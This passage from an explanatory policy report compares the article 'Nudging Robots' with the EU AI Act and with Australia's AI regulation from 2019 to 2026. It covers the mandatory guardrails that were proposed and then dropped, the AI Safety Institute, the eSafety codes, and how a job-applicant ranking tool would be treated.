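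The White Paper used a cruder division between high-risk applications and all others. In general, an application would be high-risk only if both its sector and its use were risky. Recruitment was an exception that would always count as high-risk, because of its importance to people's lives and the EU's existing law on equality at work. The Act's entry that now covers the shortlist tool can be traced to this exception and shows no visible influence from "Nudging Robots".

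The duties in the Act's high-risk tier come from an even older source, EU product safety law, which also uses technical standards and assessments before sale. That law had been sorting medical devices into risk classes for more than twenty years when "Nudging Robots" appeared.

Nobody seems to have identified a preparatory document for the Act that cites "Nudging Robots". The proposal's impact assessment and supporting studies are long enough that a citation in a footnote could have been missed, but such a citation would not show that the Act's risk tiers came from the article. The article and the Act share the idea that greater risks deserve more attention, which was common among regulators by 2017. The article's more distinctive advice was to begin with signals and study the industry before making rules, and the Act's drafters did not follow that order.

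## How it compares with Australian government proposals

The Australian government moved towards binding rules for high-risk AI in 2023 and 2024, but dropped the idea in 2025. It now relies on voluntary guidance, existing law and a new institute that studies AI risks. Much of this resembles what "Nudging Robots" recommended, because the government has sent signals to companies and begun to build public expertise. It has not introduced general rules for the riskiest uses, the step Guihot and colleagues expected to come last.

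### The first signals and the 2023 draft

In 2019 the government adopted eight voluntary AI Ethics Principles, developed from a discussion paper by Data61, the digital research arm of the national science agency, CSIRO. The principles carried no penalties and were a form of nudging in the article's sense.

On 1 June 2023 the government published a discussion paper, *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia*, to ask what further steps it should take. AI adoption in Australia was still fairly low, as the law firm Sidley's *Australian Government Commences Public Consultation on National Regulatory Framework* (2023) noted. The discussion paper outlined three levels of risk. The lowest covered effects that were limited, brief or reversible, and the middle level covered serious, lasting effects that were hard to reverse, as Mondaq's *Calculated risk* (2023) describes. The highest covered effects that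 were "systemic, irreversible or perpetual", with surgical robots and the split-second decisions of self-driving cars as examples.

A tool that ranks job applicants would have fit best in the middle level. Losing a job opportunity can do lasting damage to one person, but the harm is hardly systemic unless many employers use the same tool.

Weatherall, Bednarz and colleagues (2023) pointed out a flaw in the levels in *ADM+S submission to the Safe and responsible AI in Australia discussion paper*, written on behalf of a national research centre on automated decision-making. If a system wrongly stops someone's welfare payments, the harm looks reversible because the agency can restore the money, but the person may have become homeless in the meantime. Weatherall and colleagues also asked who would decide a system's level, since the company that knows most about it may have reasons to understate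 the risk.

According to the law firm HSF Kramer (2023), the consultation drew more than 500 submissions, of which the government published 448. The Australian Government's *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia Consultation, Interim Response* (January 2024) reported broad agreement that companies' voluntary commitments were not enough for systems capable of causing harm. Such commitments closely resemble the article's first step, but the consultation recorded the opinions of people who chose to respond and did not measure how companies had behaved. Businesses found the many sets of AI principles hard to navigate and wanted practical instructions.

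The government responded to both by promising to consult on mandatory rules and by asking the National AI Centre, a government body that promotes AI adoption, to work with industry on a single voluntary standard.

### The 2024 guardrails

The Voluntary AI Safety Standard came out in September 2024 with the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' proposals paper, *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2024). The standard and the proposed law each had ten "guardrails", nine of them essentially the same. The department wrote that companies adopting the standard would be preparing for future regulation. The government was therefore using a signal as "Nudging Robots" suggested, and giving companies a reason to take it seriously.

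For the binding version, the department needed a definition of high risk. It dropped the three levels and proposed six principles, which organisations would apply to their own systems. They would consider the risk of harm to:

- an individual's human rights
- an individual's physical or mental health or safety
- an individual's legal position, including through defamation, or other interests of similar weight
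- groups of people, including the collective rights of cultural groups
- the wider economy, society, environment and rule of law.

The sixth principle was the severity and extent of all these harms, including how likely they were and how many people they would affect. This is closer to the article's idea of risk than the EU's list of uses is, except that the Australian paper left the assessment to companies rather than a regulator.

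The sixth principle also allowed a company to consider how well its existing precautions worked. A developer could have argued that its safeguards made a system low-risk and therefore exempt from the rules requiring safeguards. The department asked whether a list of high-risk uses would be clearer, and a list would at least have closed this loophole.

The guardrails would have applied to general-purpose models whatever their risk, because nobody can foresee all their uses. Companies training large, advanced models with potentially dangerous capabilities would also have had to tell the government about the training runs.

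Under the ten guardrails, organisations would have had to:

1. publish a process that makes someone accountable for compliance
2. identify and reduce risks
3. protect their systems and check the quality and origin of their data
4. test systems before release and monitor them afterwards
5. make sure that people can oversee a system and intervene
6. tell people when AI helps to make decisions about them, when they are dealing with AI, and when AI generated the content they see
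7. let affected people challenge the results
8. share information about risks with others in the supply chain
9. keep records that outsiders can check
10. assess and certify their compliance before putting a system on the market.

The department would have divided this work between developers and "deployers", the organisations that use AI to provide a product or service. It did not decide whether the developer, an outside body or a regulator would make the final assessment. It thought the government might need to start with one arrangement and switch to another later where few people had the expertise.

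The department offered three ways of turning the guardrails into law and did not choose between them.

| Option | How it would work | Who would enforce it | Main weakness the department identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain-specific | Agencies add the guardrails to existing laws, sector by sector | Existing regulators | Gaps and inconsistencies between sectors |
| Framework | One statute defines high risk and the guardrails, which bind only where other laws adopt them | Existing regulators | Existing laws may not reach developers |
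| Whole-of-economy | An Australian AI Act imposes the duties directly | An AI regulator, either new or an existing one with a wider role | Possible overlap with other laws, and the time and money needed to set up a regulator |

"Nudging Robots" gives some support to both the first option and the third. The department thought the domain-specific approach would let the government learn as it regulated, much like the article's second step. But it warned that some regulators might not act because they lacked money or technical skill. A single AI regulator could develop that skill and share it with the others, though the government would have to write the statute before the regulator had learned anything.

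### What became of the guardrails

The guardrails seemed to gain support in November 2024, when a Senate committee recommended the third option, a dedicated statute for high-risk uses. But in August 2025 the Productivity Commission, the government's independent economic adviser, urged it to pause the guardrails until agencies had reviewed existing laws for gaps. The Commission saw AI-specific rules as a last resort and worried that they would hold back a technology that could raise productivity.

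That October the National AI Centre replaced the voluntary standard with its Guidance for AI Adoption, which reduced the ten guardrails to six practices. These include deciding who is accountable, measuring risks and keeping people in control. The shorter version is probably easier for a small business to follow.

In the National AI Plan of 2 December 2025, the government chose to build on existing law and did not proceed with the mandatory guardrails. It argued that Australia's laws were largely technology-neutral, meaning they apply whether a person or a machine causes the harm, and that existing regulators knew their own sectors best. It also wanted to attract investment and encourage businesses to use AI. The plan left room for new rules where existing law proved inadequate.

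This was a considerable change from 2024, when the government had described the regulatory system as unfit for the distinct risks of AI. The department had argued for the guardrails partly so that Australian rules would match those abroad, and that argument had since weakened. Canada's AI bill, the model for the third option, lapsed in January 2025. President Trump revoked the American order on AI safety the same month, and by November the European Commission was proposing to delay the EU's rules for high-risk AI. But the gaps the department had found in Australian law did not depend on what other countries did.

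The decision also weakened the incentive to follow the voluntary guidance. A company that adopted the standard in 2024 could expect to save work when the law took effect. In 2026 it has less reason to spend money on following the guidance if its competitors do not, although customers may still ask for evidence of good practice.

The government's approach also differs from the article's in whom it tries to influence. Guihot and colleagues wanted the government to nudge developers, but companies overseas build most of the advanced models that Australians use. The first version of the voluntary standard concentrated on deployers, who can pass the pressure on to developers only if they are important enough customers. A large AI company might give an Australian bank a useful answer about its training data, but it is unlikely to do the same for a dental practice.

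### The AI Safety Institute

In November 2025 the government announced a A$29.9 million AI Safety Institute, to start work in early 2026. It is to test advanced AI systems, monitor emerging risks and advise ministers and regulators. The institute could supply much of the knowledge that "Nudging Robots" called on public regulators to gather, with less reliance on developers.

The institute came late by the standard of "Nudging Robots". Australia set up this permanent body to study the risks only after it had drafted guardrails with the help of a temporary expert group and then dropped them. If the institute finds a serious problem, it must persuade a regulator or minister to act.

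This arrangement is common. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers jurisdictions that have influence over AI but no developer of the most advanced models. In this sample, almost every body that evaluated AI lacked the power to act on its findings, and none of the jurisdictions outside the EU legally required developers to have their models evaluated.

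The risk of regulatory capture is lower when one body studies the technology and others regulate it, as Britain arranged when it prepared its law on self-driving vehicles. Companies may also speak more openly to an institute that cannot fine them. But the arrangement is useful only if a regulator has the legal power and staff to follow up the institute's findings.

### Binding rules in one area

Online safety is one area where binding rules for very serious AI risks did follow. Under the Online Safety Act 2021, industry bodies draft codes on illegal and harmful material. The eSafety Commissioner, the national regulator, can make a code enforceable by registering it, or write a standard herself if the draft is not good enough.

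When search engines began to add generative AI, the Commissioner asked the industry to change its draft code. She registered the new version in September 2023, and it came into force the following March. Among other duties, the code requires search companies to take appropriate steps to keep AI features from returning child sexual abuse material. In June 2024 she registered a standard of her own, which covers some of the riskiest generative AI services and the platforms that distribute openly available models.

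The regulator told the industry what she expected, worked with it and then imposed duties covering the most serious harms. This is the closest Australia has come to the whole sequence in "Nudging Robots". She could do it because Parliament had already given her the power to reject a code. The harm was also unusually easy to rank, as hardly anyone disputes that child sexual abuse material deserves priority. People agree much less about how serious a biased hiring tool is.

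### Existing law or new duties

The case for relying on existing law is strongest where a capable regulator already checks products before sale. Australia's Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA) does this for medical devices, including software, and has told developers what evidence it wants about the data behind their models. A separate AI regulator would need medical expertise of its own or would have to defer to the TGA. Industry groups preferred relying on existing law in the 2023 consultation, partly because companies would not have to answer to two authorities for the same product.

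Consumer groups and academics were more likely to want new laws. In its *Submission to the proposal for mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings* (October 2024), the think tank Per Capita called for an Australian AI Act, an AI Commissioner and a published list of high-risk settings. Reset Tech Australia, which campaigns on digital harms, went further in its *Response to the Safe and Responsible AI in Australia discussion paper*, advising the government to avoid voluntary and co-regulatory models. That would rule out the first step in "Nudging Robots" and at least one form of the hybrid governance it favoured.

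The best argument for new duties comes from the department's own analysis. Many Australian laws apply to the business that uses an AI system but not to the company that built it, even though often only the builder can inspect the training data or correct the model. Clearer guidance cannot fix this, because regulators can enforce only the duties that the law imposes.

Weatherall and colleagues said that any duty to reduce risk, whether under a new AI Act or existing law, needs an "or what?", meaning liability for harm and a credible threat of enforcement. They thought Australia did not have enough of either, since some harms from AI had no legal remedy and regulators were overworked. An AI Act would not have helped much without inspectors. But relying on existing law gives the same regulators even more work, because they must decide how statutes written for human decisions apply to software.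 Existing law therefore seems reasonable for medical devices but inadequate for hiring, where no regulator examines the tools before employers use them.

### The job-application tool in Australia

In 2024, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources gave the example of an automated service that scans CVs and determines whether applicants are suitable. The service would be high-risk because it could shut people out of work and discriminate against some groups. Software that fills in payroll forms from attendance records probably would not be high-risk. The vendor of a tool that only ranks applicants might have argued that the recruiter determines who is suitable, but the EU's guidance rejects that argument.

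If the guardrails had become law, the developer would have had to check its training data for bias, test the tool and certify its compliance before selling it. The employer would have had to tell applicants about the tool, give them a way to challenge the result and have a competent person oversee the tool.

No law now requires these measures as a package. The voluntary guidance recommends some of them, and federal law already prohibits employers from discriminating on grounds such as sex, race, age and disability. Employers must also take reasonable steps to prevent sex discrimination at work, a duty that probably extends to hiring, so existing law does not rely only on complaints. But rejected applicants will complain only if they suspect that something went wrong, and they have little reason to suspect it if they never see how they were ranked.

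Amendments to the Privacy Act, due to take effect on 10 December 2026, should help a little. Organisations that use personal information in automated decisions with significant effects on people will have to say so in their privacy policies. Such decisions would probably include choosing who gets an interview. Most small businesses are exempt from the Act. The rule also does not require anyone to test the tool, and few people read a privacy policy before applying for a job.

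### Citations and submissions

None of the 112 footnotes in the 2024 proposals paper cites "Nudging Robots" or any other work by its three authors. The department did use legal scholarship, including a 2023 article on regulating AI risks by the American law professor Margot Kaminski.

Web searches found no submissions by Guihot or Suzor to the government's consultations, but the public record is incomplete. More than fifty of the 2023 submissions are unpublished. According to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Published responses* page, most of the 300 or more submitters to the 2024 consultation agreed to publication, so some did not.

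Some of the authors' colleagues did take part. Suzor belongs to the research centre for which Weatherall and colleagues wrote a submission in 2023 and Weatherall, Angus and colleagues (2024) wrote *ADM+S Submission to the Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence*. Law researchers at Queensland University of Technology also responded in 2023, in *Discussion Paper Submission* by Simcock, Godfrey and colleagues (2023). None of the three authors is among the contributors to any of these submissions.

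In 2021 the Australian Human Rights Commission recommended an AI Safety Commissioner who would help regulators build technical expertise, an idea much like the second step in "Nudging Robots". The closest link found is that the Commission's *Human Rights in the Digital Age* (2023) cites a different work, *Artificial Intelligence, Robots and the Law* (2020), a book that Guihot wrote with the legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses. The Commission sent its 2023 paper to the United Nations as material for an international agreement on digital technology.
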